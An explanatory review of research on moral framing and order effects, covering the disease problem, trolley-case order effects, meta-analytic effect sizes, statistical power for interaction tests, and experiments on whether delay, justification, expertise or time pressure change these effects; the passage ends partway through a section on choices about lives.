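# Whether reflection, delay and giving reasons reduce framing and order effects in moral judgment

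## What are moral framing and order effects, and why might more thought reduce them?

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. An order effect is a change in the judgment of a case caused by which case the person saw before it. Both occur in moral judgment, even when lives are at stake. A common first guess is that people show these effects because they answer too fast. If so, the effects should be smaller in people who wait before answering, have to explain their answer, or are reflective by habit. Experimenters have tested each of these predictions.

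Philosophers often use "framing effect" for shifts in judgment caused by either wording or order. Psychologists usually use it only for wording, which is safer because something that reduces wording effects might not reduce order effects.

### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

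| | Worded as lives saved | Worded as deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure programme | 200 people saved | 400 people die |
| Risky programme | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Share choosing the sure programme | 72% | 22% |

The framing gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares choosing an option under the two wordings. Here it is 50 points.

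The reason to expect the same answer under both wordings is that they describe the same programmes. If 200 of 600 people live, the other 400 die, and the two descriptions of the risky programme are equivalent in the same way. The sure and risky programmes also have the same expected number of survivors, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 people comes to 200. A person may reasonably prefer either programme, but it is much harder to defend preferring the sure one when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the risky one when they are described as deaths. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, use the term "invariance" for the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Some critics reply that the choice of frame itself conveys information, but most research on the problem treats the wordings as equivalent.

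Prospect theory, the explanation offered in the 1981 paper, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. On this account, the wording sets the reference point before the person has weighed the options. "Saved" leads readers to start from 600 dead, so 200 certain survivors seem worth more than a one-third chance of 600 (v(200) > ⅓ × v(600), where v is subjective value). When the wording is "die", they start from nobody dead, and 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 (v(−400) < ⅔ × v(−600)). People also tend to give middling probabilities too little weight relative to certainties, which strengthens both preferences.

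### The trolley cases

Studies of order effects usually use a family of dilemmas that the philosopher Philippa Foot began and Judith Jarvis Thomson extended. In Switch, a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the vehicle is to shove a person into its path. Drop replaces the shove with a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim. Most people accept diverting the vehicle but object to shoving the person.

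How people rate the diversion depends on what they have just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this, along with the effect of an enforced delay, in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They had people with graduate degrees rate these acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2, on the good side of neutral, when it came first and 4.2, slightly on the bad side, when it came after Push or Drop. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

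Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) found the same lopsided pattern in *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*. Demaree-Cotton (2016) tabulates their figures in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*. Of the participants who judged the diversion first, 94% called it morally acceptable, compared with 78% of those who had already judged the pushing case. Acceptance of pushing was nearly the same in both orders (46% and 48%).

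Such shifts count as a fault because nothing about the tracks or the people on them has changed. Demaree-Cotton argues that someone who judges the diversion wrong is committed to judging it wrong when a speaker describes it in a Scottish accent, and that wording and order are no more morally relevant than the accent. This argument seems slightly weaker for order than for wording, since an earlier case can draw attention to a consideration that bears on the next.

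### How large the wording effects are

The 50-point gap in the original disease problem is unusually large. In the meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 published experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative wordings of a moral scenario. The average effect was d = 0.50 in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version.

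The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.50 means that the average person in one group is at about the 69th percentile of the other. When people choose between two options and split about evenly overall, a standard conversion puts d = 0.50 at a gap of roughly 22 percentage points between the shares of each group choosing a given option. The original disease problem has a d of about 1.2.

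The published record probably overstates the effect. The collection had few small studies with weak results, and many studies clustered along the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the small ones scatter evenly around the average. It added 93 studies and lowered the estimate to d = 0.22, or a gap of about 10 points. This figure is rough because the correction assumes that unpublished studies explain the uneven scatter, but its confidence interval (0.16 to 0.28) excludes zero.

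The meta-analysis is the largest summary of moral framing effects, but it did not test whether people who think longer show smaller ones. It did test other moderators, meaning features of a study that go with larger or smaller effects. The unmodified disease problem gave somewhat larger effects than all other scenarios together (0.55 against 0.46). Effects did not differ reliably between life-and-death and milder scenarios, between students and other people, or between online and laboratory studies. The meta-analysis also leaves out order effects, and about 85% of the effect sizes in its comparison of scenarios come from the disease problem or close variants of it.

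The meta-analysis supported one side of a philosophical dispute. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of its authors, had argued earlier that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that the effects are too small to justify that conclusion, and estimated their size by subtraction. If 88% of people make a judgment in one order and 66% in the other, then 22% would have judged differently had the order changed, and 78% would not. On average across the significant effects in the literature, about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, and Demaree-Cotton was inclined to think this was enough to trust moral intuitions initially.

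McDonald and colleagues object that this analysis missed many published studies and that its subtraction does not give the intended probability. They are right on the second point, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a difference between groups. If 30 people in 100 would move one way and 10 the other, the groups would differ by only 20 points, even though 40 people would change their answer. The analysis's 80% figure is therefore better read as a maximum for stability than as an estimate of it.

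Even so, the two analyses conflict less than the exchange suggests. Demaree-Cotton excluded the disease problem because choosing a programme is a different task from judging what is morally right, and nearly all the results in the table are order effects. The two analyses therefore cover largely different evidence, but their effect sizes are similar. One has an average gap of 20 points, and the other has a d that converts to about 22 points before correction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much instability a trustworthy judgment can have, which no experiment will settle.

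### Two expectations about thinking harder

The hope that more thought will reduce these effects draws on dual-process theory, the view that people make judgments through a fast, automatic process and a slower, effortful one that can check and override the first. On this view, a framing effect is a shallow first reaction. Readers recoil from the phrase "400 people will die" and choose the gamble. With more time, they notice that 400 deaths leave 200 survivors, and the phrase affects them less. Order effects can be explained similarly, with the alarm people feel at Push carrying over to Switch until slower reasoning discounts it.

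The trolley results complicate this dual-process account. Lanteri and colleagues attribute verdicts on the pushing case to emotion and verdicts on the diversion to reasoning, partly because other researchers' brain-imaging and response-time studies suggest that people process the two cases differently. But it was the supposedly reasoned verdict, on the diversion, that changed with the order of the cases. Following the philosopher Peter Unger, they discuss the possibility that people may shape later answers to agree with earlier ones. An order effect of that sort would come from reasoning, so more reasoning might not reduce it. Their experiment did not vary how much people thought, though, so it does not refute the dual-process account.

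The rival expectation is that framing effects persist despite further thought, as visual illusions do. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to people who know that its size hasn't changed. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that framing effects "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". They were describing people who had noticed that their answers to the two versions of the disease problem conflicted. Even after rereading, these people still wanted the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent. The explanation is that people seldom restate a problem in neutral terms before thinking about it. They treat "200 saved" as a gain because it is described as one, and they reason from there.

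LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, contrasted these two views and noted that many researchers had come to accept the first based on a few studies with mixed results. If framing is a shallow reaction, a forced delay should narrow the gap between responses to different wordings, and time pressure should widen it. If framing is more like an illusion, speed should make little difference, because people would spend the extra time weighing options they already see as gains or losses.

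On the first view, asking for reasons should help, because a person who has to defend a choice looks past the wording and may notice the other way to describe the options. If the effect is an illusion, it would persist, because people would give reasons that suit the frame they read. Those who read about survivors would write about saving 200 people for certain, and those who read about deaths would write about refusing to condemn 400 people.

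The first view predicts a smaller gap among people who are reflective by temperament, and the second predicts the same gap as among everyone else. But LeBoeuf and Shafir expected reflective people to answer more consistently when they see both wordings, since they are more likely to notice that the two match and to keep their answers in line. That consistency would not mean that the first wording had failed to sway them.

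Which view is right matters to anyone collecting moral labels, the recorded judgments of cases that developers use to train or test AI systems, because slow, reasoned answers cost more than quick ones. If the first view is right, paying more gets labels that depend less on the wording or order of the cases, but if the second is right, it may get longer explanations of the same unstable verdicts.

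## How would an experiment show that reflection reduces a framing effect?

An experiment that can tell these two views apart needs four groups of people. Two groups read the disease problem worded as lives saved, and two read it worded as deaths. In each pair, one group answers normally and the other answers under a reflection manipulation, meaning anything the experimenter does to make people think more before answering, such as a delay, an instruction or a request for reasons. To measure how much reflection reduces the framing effect, the experimenter subtracts the framing gap with reflection from the gap without it. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because it measures how much the size of the wording effect depends on reflection.

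### Why a change in the average is not enough

Reflection can change what people choose without changing how much the wording sways them. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the risky programme without reflecting, alongside two invented outcomes for people who reflected.

| | Worded as lives saved | Worded as deaths | Average | Framing gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reflection | 28 | 68 | 48 | 40 |
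| Reflection, outcome A | 43 | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Reflection, outcome B | 38 | 58 | 48 | 20 |

Only outcome B is evidence that reflection reduces the framing effect, because the gap between the two wordings halves while the average stays the same. In outcome A, reflection makes people much more willing to gamble under both wordings but doesn't change the gap.

A large change in the average can also make a framing effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 94% of reflective people chose the risky programme under the "deaths" wording and 75% chose it under the other. The gap would be 19 points, less than half of the original 40-point gap between 68% and 28%. But the odds of choosing the risky programme would still be more than five times as high under the "deaths" wording, as they were originally. The gap shrinks mostly because percentages near 100% have little room to rise. When reflection moves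 the average a long way, it is worth checking that the reduction also appears in the odds.

Another mistake is to test the framing effect separately with and without reflection, and conclude that reflection removed it because only the test without reflection was significant. Say there are 50 people in each of the four groups, and the gap between frames is 22 points without reflection (40% against 62%) and 16 points with it (42% against 58%). The first gap is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.11), but the two gaps differ by only 6 points. If reflection had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about two times in three.

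Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this error among the likely reasons so many published interaction studies appear to have worked. The one reason it ranks higher is that researchers whose planned test fails look for an interaction elsewhere, for instance by splitting the sample at the median of some trait. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned tests before collecting data, makes that harder to do unnoticed.

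### How many people the test needs

The 28% and 68% in the table are the shares that LeBoeuf and Shafir found when they gave the disease problem to students. A gap that large is easy to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

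n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S ÷ D²

D is the difference to detect, and S is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the groups, where p is the share of a group choosing the risky programme. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power.

For the framing gap alone, S is 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.419, and D is 0.40. Detecting it therefore takes 7.84 × 0.419 ÷ 0.16, or about 20 people in each of two groups.

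Now suppose that reflection halves the gap, to 38% against 58%. There are four groups, so S grows to 0.898. The difference to detect is the 40-point gap minus the 20-point gap, so D is 0.20. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.898 ÷ 0.04, or about 176 people per group, which raises the total from about 40 to about 700.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this kind of jump in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With the same number of participants, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of the estimate of a main effect such as the framing gap, because it combines four averages instead of two, each from a group half as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. The required sample size grows with the square of that factor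 of four, so the study needs 16 times as many participants. The multiple here is nearer 17 because answers vary slightly more when the shares are closer to 50%.

The required number depends heavily on how much good reflection does. These figures come from the same formula, starting each time from the 40-point gap:

| If reflection reduces the gap by | Gap with reflection | People per group | People in total |
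| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 points | 45 | 180 |
| 70% | 12 points | 91 | 364 |
| 50% | 20 points | 176 | 704 |
| 25% | 30 points | 685 | 2,740 |

A fairly small study is enough to test whether reflection eliminates a framing effect, but it will usually miss a partial reduction, which seems more likely. With 21 people in each of the four groups, a study could comfortably detect the original framing gap but would have only about a 16% chance of detecting that reflection had halved it.

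In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, Sommet and colleagues (2023) examined 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals and found that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that reflection doesn't help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find that an enforced delay reduced order effects, but how informative that result is depends on how small a reduction their sample could have detected.

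Positive results from small studies are also suspect. With 21 people per group, the observed reduction must be about 40 points, the whole original gap, to be statistically significant. So if reflection actually halves the framing effect, the only small studies with a significant reduction will be those in which the effect seems, by chance, to have disappeared.

### How to support the claim that reflection does nothing

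A non-significant result can mean either that reflection has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, helps distinguish the two. If the gap between frames is 40 points without reflection and 36 points with it, and there are 50 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −22 to 30 points. Reflection could then remove three-quarters of the framing effect or make it much larger. With 1,000 people per group, the interval runs from −2 to 10 points, which rules out reflection halving the framing effect.

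An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Before collecting data, the researcher names the smallest change in the gap that would matter, say 10 points. The test then checks whether the data rule out a change of 10 points or more in either direction, which they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10. The study with 50 people per group would fail by a wide margin, while the study with 1,000 per group would pass, since its interval runs from about −1 to 9.

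Showing that an effect is negligible takes even more people than finding a moderate one. If reflection does nothing, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 720 people in each of the four groups for 80% power. With a 20-point margin it needs about 180, but passing would show only that reflection doesn't halve the gap. The choice of margin depends on how large a reduction matters for the purpose at hand, which statistics can't settle. A 5-point reduction might not matter to someone deciding whether to pay for slower moral labels, but it might matter to a philosopher asking whether reflection helps at all.

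### Showing people one version or both

The calculations so far assume a between-subjects design, and most of the evidence comes from studies of that kind. In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, 86 articles used between-subjects designs and 19 used within-subjects designs, in which each person sees both wordings.

A between-subjects experiment measures the difference between groups cleanly, because participants have no earlier answer to stay consistent with. But it can't show how the effect is spread across people. If wording moves the average rating by half a point on a 7-point scale, it might have moved half the participants by one point, or one in eight by four points. McDonald and colleagues call this an open question that only well-designed within-subjects studies can answer. The spread matters because reflection might help a few very suggestible people a great deal and not affect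 anyone else.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) also argue that between-subjects designs can't accurately estimate how far moral framing effects extend. They tested four types of framing effect by showing the same people both framings, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

People who see both versions may notice the match and repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide a framing effect on that first answer. Researchers try to prevent this by putting a delay or unrelated questions between the two versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir, for example, left about 50 minutes between the two versions of the disease problem and gave the programmes new names. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago point out in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers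 are assuming that people who see through the test will override their first answers. They ran three experiments on how well the usual ways of disguising the match work.

Reflective people are the most likely to notice that two versions of a case match, which is an especially serious problem for a study of reflection. One remedy is to compare only each participant's first answer, which makes the comparison between-subjects.

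People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to wording. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) notes that people often consider stability a signature feature of moral judgment, although few researchers had tested it directly. A within-subjects study therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same wording twice. If 25% of people switch when the wording changes and 15% switch when it doesn't, most of the switching isn't a framing effect. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake a manipulation that merely made people answer more carefully for one that made them less susceptible to framing.

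Effect sizes from the two designs are also not comparable. The within-subjects d divides the average difference between framings by how much people's changes vary, whereas the between-subjects d divides it by how much their answers vary. McDonald and colleagues found d = 0.67 within subjects and 0.50 between subjects, but this doesn't show that framing is stronger when people see both versions, and they warn against interpreting the difference.

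A sensible compromise is to give each person many different cases, half in one wording and half in the other, without repeating a case. The experimenter would assign some people to reflect throughout and others to answer normally. In this mixed design, wording varies within each person and reflection varies between people. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, mixed designs raised the power to detect interactions by 75% without extra participants. To measure an order effect, the experimenter has to compare people who saw both cases in different orders, because each person can see Switch for the first time only once.

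### Whether the manipulations make people reflect

Even a very large experiment can't test whether reflection reduces a framing effect unless its manipulation makes people reflect. Several once-popular manipulations appear not to do so. When other researchers repeated the experiments with large samples, people did not reflect more after reading questions in hard-to-read fonts, unscrambling sentences containing words such as "rational", or looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*.

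Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) compared five manipulations that still looked promising in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*. They preregistered the experiment and recruited 1,748 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform. Everyone took the CRT-2, a newer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), made up of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one of its four puzzles, a runner passes the person in second place, and participants have to say what place the runner is now in. Many people say first, but the answer is second.

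The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven conditions:

- In the passive control, people only solved the puzzles.
- In the active control, they first wrote four sentences describing an object, in case writing itself affected the scores.
- In the delay condition, a message asked them to think carefully for at least 20 seconds before answering each puzzle.
- In the memory condition, they first wrote about a time when careful reasoning had served them well.
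- In the justification condition, they explained each answer in a sentence or more.
- In the training condition, they first answered three questions that illustrate common biases, read explanations of the right answers, and summarised what they had learned.
- The last condition combined training with justification.

The table gives the average time people spent on the four puzzles and how far each manipulation raised scores, in standard deviations (d).

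| Condition | Seconds on the puzzles | Gain over passive control | Gain over active control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive control | 75 | – | – |
| Active control | 77 | – | – |
| Delay | 91 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Memory | 72 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Justification | 250 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Training | 82 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Training and justification | 221 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

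Asking people for reasons and training them both increased reflection, and combining the two gave no clear further benefit. Delay and memory recall, which researchers use far more often, did not increase it. This is a problem for research on framing, because if delay fails to reduce a framing effect, that may only mean that delay did not produce reflection.

The delay in this experiment was weak. People could answer before the 20 seconds were up, and 45% of them did so on at least one puzzle. The active control group already spent about 19 seconds per puzzle, so waiting the full 20 seconds would have added little time for a typical person. People who waited on every puzzle scored higher than those who did not (2.70 against 2.02 out of 4), but careful people are also more likely to follow instructions. For that reason, Isler and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, and they suggested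 that future studies force people to wait.

A larger follow-up by the same group, with 3,667 participants and a different set of puzzles, did make participants wait, but delays of 10 and 20 seconds still had almost no effect (d = 0.01 and 0.02). Training remained effective (d = 0.58 for the full version), while asking for reasons helped much less than before (d = 0.19). Time pressure lowered scores, so hurried participants did clearly worse than those made to wait. An experiment that compared only those two groups might have concluded that waiting improved scores, when in fact hurrying had lowered them. For the same reason, a study of framing needs a group that answers at its own pace.

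### What to measure as a sign of reflection

Researchers usually check a manipulation by measuring how long people took, how hard they tried, or how well they reasoned. These measures can diverge widely. In the results above, people who had the training spent only 82 seconds on the puzzles, barely longer than the controls, but scored about half a standard deviation higher. People who gave reasons took 250 seconds, but they spent some of that time typing. A longer response time shows little more than that people obeyed a delay.

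Effort is harder to observe, so researchers often ask people how much they relied on reason. In the 2020 comparison, people who justified their answers scored higher than the controls but did not report relying more on reason. In the follow-up, telling people to use reason raised their reports of reflection but not their scores. Self-reports may partly record what people think the experimenter wants to hear.

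Performance on puzzles is better evidence of quality, because the puzzles have right answers. But Isler and colleagues acknowledge that the CRT-2 depends a good deal on careful reading, and that their training might have improved people's test-taking by showing them similar questions. Someone who has learned to look for trick questions won't necessarily see that "200 people will be saved" also means that 400 will die.

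For the disease problem, a closer check would be to ask people, after they have chosen, how many die under the programme that saves 200, and whether they had thought of it that way while deciding. Asking before they chose would in effect show them both wordings, because they would have to work out the number of deaths.

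## Do slower answers show smaller effects, and hurried answers larger ones?

Framing effects grow when people have only about a second to choose, although most of the evidence comes from choices about money. It is much less clear that the effects shrink when people take longer than usual. In the most direct test with moral cases, an enforced delay did not detectably reduce framing or order effects. The test was large enough to detect a halving of the framing gap, but a smaller reduction could easily have gone undetected.

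### Making academics wait

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran this test on people with graduate degrees, whom they contacted through philosophy and other departments at American universities. The sample included 497 people with degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with degrees in other subjects. Many philosophers already know the trolley cases, and some know the research on framing. If training makes anyone's judgments less sensitive to the wording or order of such cases, it should do so for philosophers.

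The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a reflection condition. They asked this group to give considered answers, to think of arguments for and against their first reaction, and to consider how they would respond to variants of the case or to "different ways of describing the case". This last request comes close to telling participants how to avoid a framing effect. After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds with the text still on the screen, and could then take as long as they liked to answer. The other half received no special instructions.

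Everyone rated two trolley cases, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They then chose between a sure and a risky programme in two rescue problems, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each person read one problem worded as lives saved and the other worded as deaths.

People in the reflection condition spent nearly twice as long on each case:

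| Median time to answer | No instructions | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trolley case | 49 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Second trolley case | 34 seconds | 66 seconds |
| First rescue problem | 45 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Second rescue problem | 33 seconds | 59 seconds |

People took well over 15 seconds longer in every case, so they did more than wait for the delay to end. They probably spent some of the extra time reading the instructions, which reappeared with each case.

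### What the delay changed

The framing effect was large in both groups of academics. In the first rescue problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among the other academics, the shares were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find that reflection significantly changed the effect of wording.

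The order effects also showed no significant interaction with reflection. When presented second, Switch was rated a full point more harshly on average, while Drop was rated more leniently, falling from 4.8 to 4.3.

Reflection did change people's judgments, though. The share of participants who gave both trolley cases the same rating fell from 54% to 39%, mostly because those who had reflected judged Drop about 0.4 standard deviations more harshly and Push slightly more harshly, while their ratings of Switch did not reliably change. So the missing interaction can't be explained by participants ignoring the instructions.

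The order of the cases still affected whether people rated them equally. When Switch came first, 24% gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the cases, but it did not detectably reduce the order effect.

The rescue problems also had an order effect. People's answers to the second problem moved towards what they would have chosen under the first problem's wording, even though the stories differed. Someone who had just read about lives saved, for example, was less inclined to gamble when the next problem described deaths. The published odds ratios imply that about 60% of people chose the risky programme in the second problem under either wording, so the framing gap had almost closed, but only because the first wording still affected people's answers. Reflection did not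 detectably alter this carry-over either.

### How much of a reduction the study could have missed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that their analysis of the first rescue problem had a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. The size of that ratio depends on how they coded their data, so the effect may not be as small as it sounds.

An odds ratio for framing is the odds of choosing the risky programme under the "deaths" wording divided by the odds under the other wording. The analysis coded wording (F) as +1 for deaths and −1 for lives saved, and it coded a second factor (R), such as reflection, as +1 or −1 in the same way. It then fitted this equation:

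log odds of the risky choice = b₀ + b₁F + b₂R + b₃FR

Changing the wording moves F by two units, from −1 to +1. This changes the log odds by 2(b₁ + b₃) with reflection and by 2(b₁ − b₃) without it, so the two framing effects differ by 4b₃ in log odds. Expressed as odds ratios, one framing effect is therefore larger than the other by a factor of the reported odds ratio raised to the fourth power, which is 1.23⁴, or about 2.3.

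The main framing effect provides a check on this reading. Its reported odds ratio is 2.7, which should be squared because only one factor changes. The result, about 7.3, fits the raw odds ratios of 7.9 for philosophers and 6.4 for the other academics.

The study had a 95% chance of detecting a drop in the framing odds ratio from about 7 to about 3, which is equivalent to the framing gap shrinking from about 42 percentage points to 25.

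The published power figures are for interactions with being a philosopher, not for the interaction between reflection and framing. Power for the reflection interaction should be slightly higher, because the reflection condition split the sample in half, whereas only about a third of participants were philosophers. The table applies the usual approximation for interactions to the study's sample size and assumes that people who received no instructions showed each effect at its overall size.

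| Effect | Overall size | Chance of detecting a halving | Chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing gap in the first rescue problem | 42 points | 99% | About 60% |
| Order effect on the rating of Switch | 1 point on the 7-point scale | About 80% | About 30% |
| Order effect on equal ratings | 22 points | About 60% | About 20% |

The framing result is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. With this sample, an observed reduction of more than about 10 points would have been statistically significant. Even if the observed reduction had been just under 10 points, its 95% confidence interval would have extended only to about 19 points, less than half of the gap. A true reduction of 5 or 10 points remains quite possible.

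The evidence on order effects is weaker. The study would probably have detected a halving of the effect on Switch, but had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a halving of the effect on equal ratings. These data are not strong enough to conclude that reflection does not reduce order effects.

It is also unclear how much reflection the delay produced. Isler and colleagues later found that forced waits of 10 and 20 seconds barely improved scores on reasoning puzzles. Fifteen seconds is arguably too short for real reflection, and the whole procedure took far less time than Sieck and Yates's 50-minute exercise. The experiment is best read as a test of a short pause and a good instruction.

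### Expertise and settled opinions

Training might reduce framing and order effects even though a short pause can't. Philosophers have often spent years on arguments about cases like these, and some have long held the same opinions about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore also compared philosophers with other academics, and expert philosophers with other philosophers.

The framing gap was 47 points among philosophers and 40 among other academics, a difference that could easily be chance. After the same fourth-power conversion, the confidence interval for the philosophers' framing odds ratio runs from about a quarter smaller than the other academics' to about twice as large. The lower end corresponds to a gap of about 34 points among philosophers, compared with 40 among the others. Training in philosophy probably doesn't reduce this framing effect by much, if at all.

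The results for order effects are less clear. In ratings of the individual cases, the order effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers. The analysis of equal ratings showed a weak trend towards a smaller order effect among philosophers (p = 0.08), and the confidence interval runs from essentially no difference to a reduction large enough to remove the effect.

Many of the philosophers knew the material well:

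| Share of philosophers claiming | Trolley problems and double effect | Framing effects and loss aversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 77% | 62% |
| Expertise | 20% | 13% |
| A stable opinion before the study | 40% | 26% |

None of these groups showed reliably smaller effects than other philosophers, and most trends were towards larger effects. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups' order effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06) and was one of eleven such comparisons, so it doesn't show that ethicists are more susceptible.

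These subgroup comparisons were also the least sensitive part of the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, they needed one group's effect to be roughly three to five times larger than the other's in odds terms (coded odds ratios between 1.3 and 1.5), so they would usually have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the results surprising and were still inclined to believe that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much.

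They also asked whether the earlier cases affected people's general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In a 2012 study by the same researchers, the order of the cases had affected philosophers' support for the doctrine. This time order had no detectable effect, with 59% endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. But philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). The earlier cases may therefore have affected a principle that philosophers might use to correct their judgments of cases.

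### One-second choices about money

Hurrying people gives much clearer results than slowing them down. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2016), a working paper that *Psychological Science* later published, students made hundreds of quick choices about gambles. In a typical trial, a student received $78 and chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all $78 and a 74% chance of losing it. The sure option read "Keep $20" half the time and "Lose $58", which leaves the same $20, the other half.

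In the first experiment, the money was imaginary, and each student made some choices with no time limit and others within one second. Without a limit, students gambled 40% of the time under the "keep" wording and 59% under the "lose" wording. With the one-second limit, they gambled 31% and 65% of the time. The time limit made students gamble less when the sure option was described as a gain and more when it was described as a loss.

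That experiment changed more than the time limit. In the hurried trials, the screen told students to respond quickly, while in most of the unhurried ones it told them to maximise their money, and only the unhurried trials showed how much they had earned. Guo and colleagues gave the same feedback in both conditions in two further experiments, which also paid people small sums for the points they won. The framing effect grew under time pressure in all three experiments:

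| Stakes | People | Time limits compared | Average response times | Framing gap with more time | Framing gap with less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary money | 195 | None and 1 second | 2.1 and 0.6 seconds | 19 points | 34 points |
| Small payments | 13 | None and 1.25 seconds | 1.6 and 0.7 seconds | 13 points | 18 points |
| Small payments | 52 | 3 seconds and 1 second | 1.4 and 0.7 seconds | 4 points | 14 points |

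Guo and colleagues interpret this as support for the dual-process view that framing effects come from a fast, intuitive system. But the people with "more time" answered in about two seconds or less. The experiments compare very fast choices with fast ones, so they are weak evidence on whether someone who already takes 45 seconds over a case would benefit from taking 77.

A simpler explanation may be that time pressure changes what people look at before they choose. *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021) describes a preregistered repeat of the first experiment with 40 students in Toronto, this time with real money at stake and eye tracking. The one-second limit again enlarged the framing effect. Under pressure, the students also looked more towards the parts of the screen that signalled a reward, and they gathered less information before choosing.

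The layout of the task shows how this could produce a framing effect. Each option appears as a pie chart, with one shade for money kept and another for money lost. The sure option is a solid disc, in the shade for money kept under the "keep" wording and in the shade for money lost under the "lose" wording. Under the "lose" wording, only the gamble shows any money kept. People who look for the shade for money kept and answer before studying the other option will therefore tend to take the sure amount under "keep" and the gamble under "lose".

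Roberts and colleagues argue that this may be a sensible way to cope with a tight deadline, and may be enough to explain the earlier results without assuming a clash between emotion and reason. If they are right, extra time reduces the framing effect by letting people look at both options. Once people had done so, further delay would not necessarily help. This would fit both the clear effect of a one-second limit and the lack of a detectable effect from making academics wait.

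Some studies of time pressure use real gains and losses instead of two descriptions of the same outcome. *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments in which time pressure made people more cautious about losses but did not affect their willingness to take risks over gains. That would narrow the difference between choices about gains and losses, which is the opposite of what happened in the framing experiments. Other experiments have found that time pressure widens the difference, so even for choices about money, it is uncertain whether haste exaggerates it.

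### Longer limits, and choices about lives

The framing gap also widens when students have one second instead of three for each choice in a long series of disease problems, shown in the same pie-chart format as the money problems. The original disease problem, however, is a whole paragraph long, and experimenters usually give people much longer to answer it.

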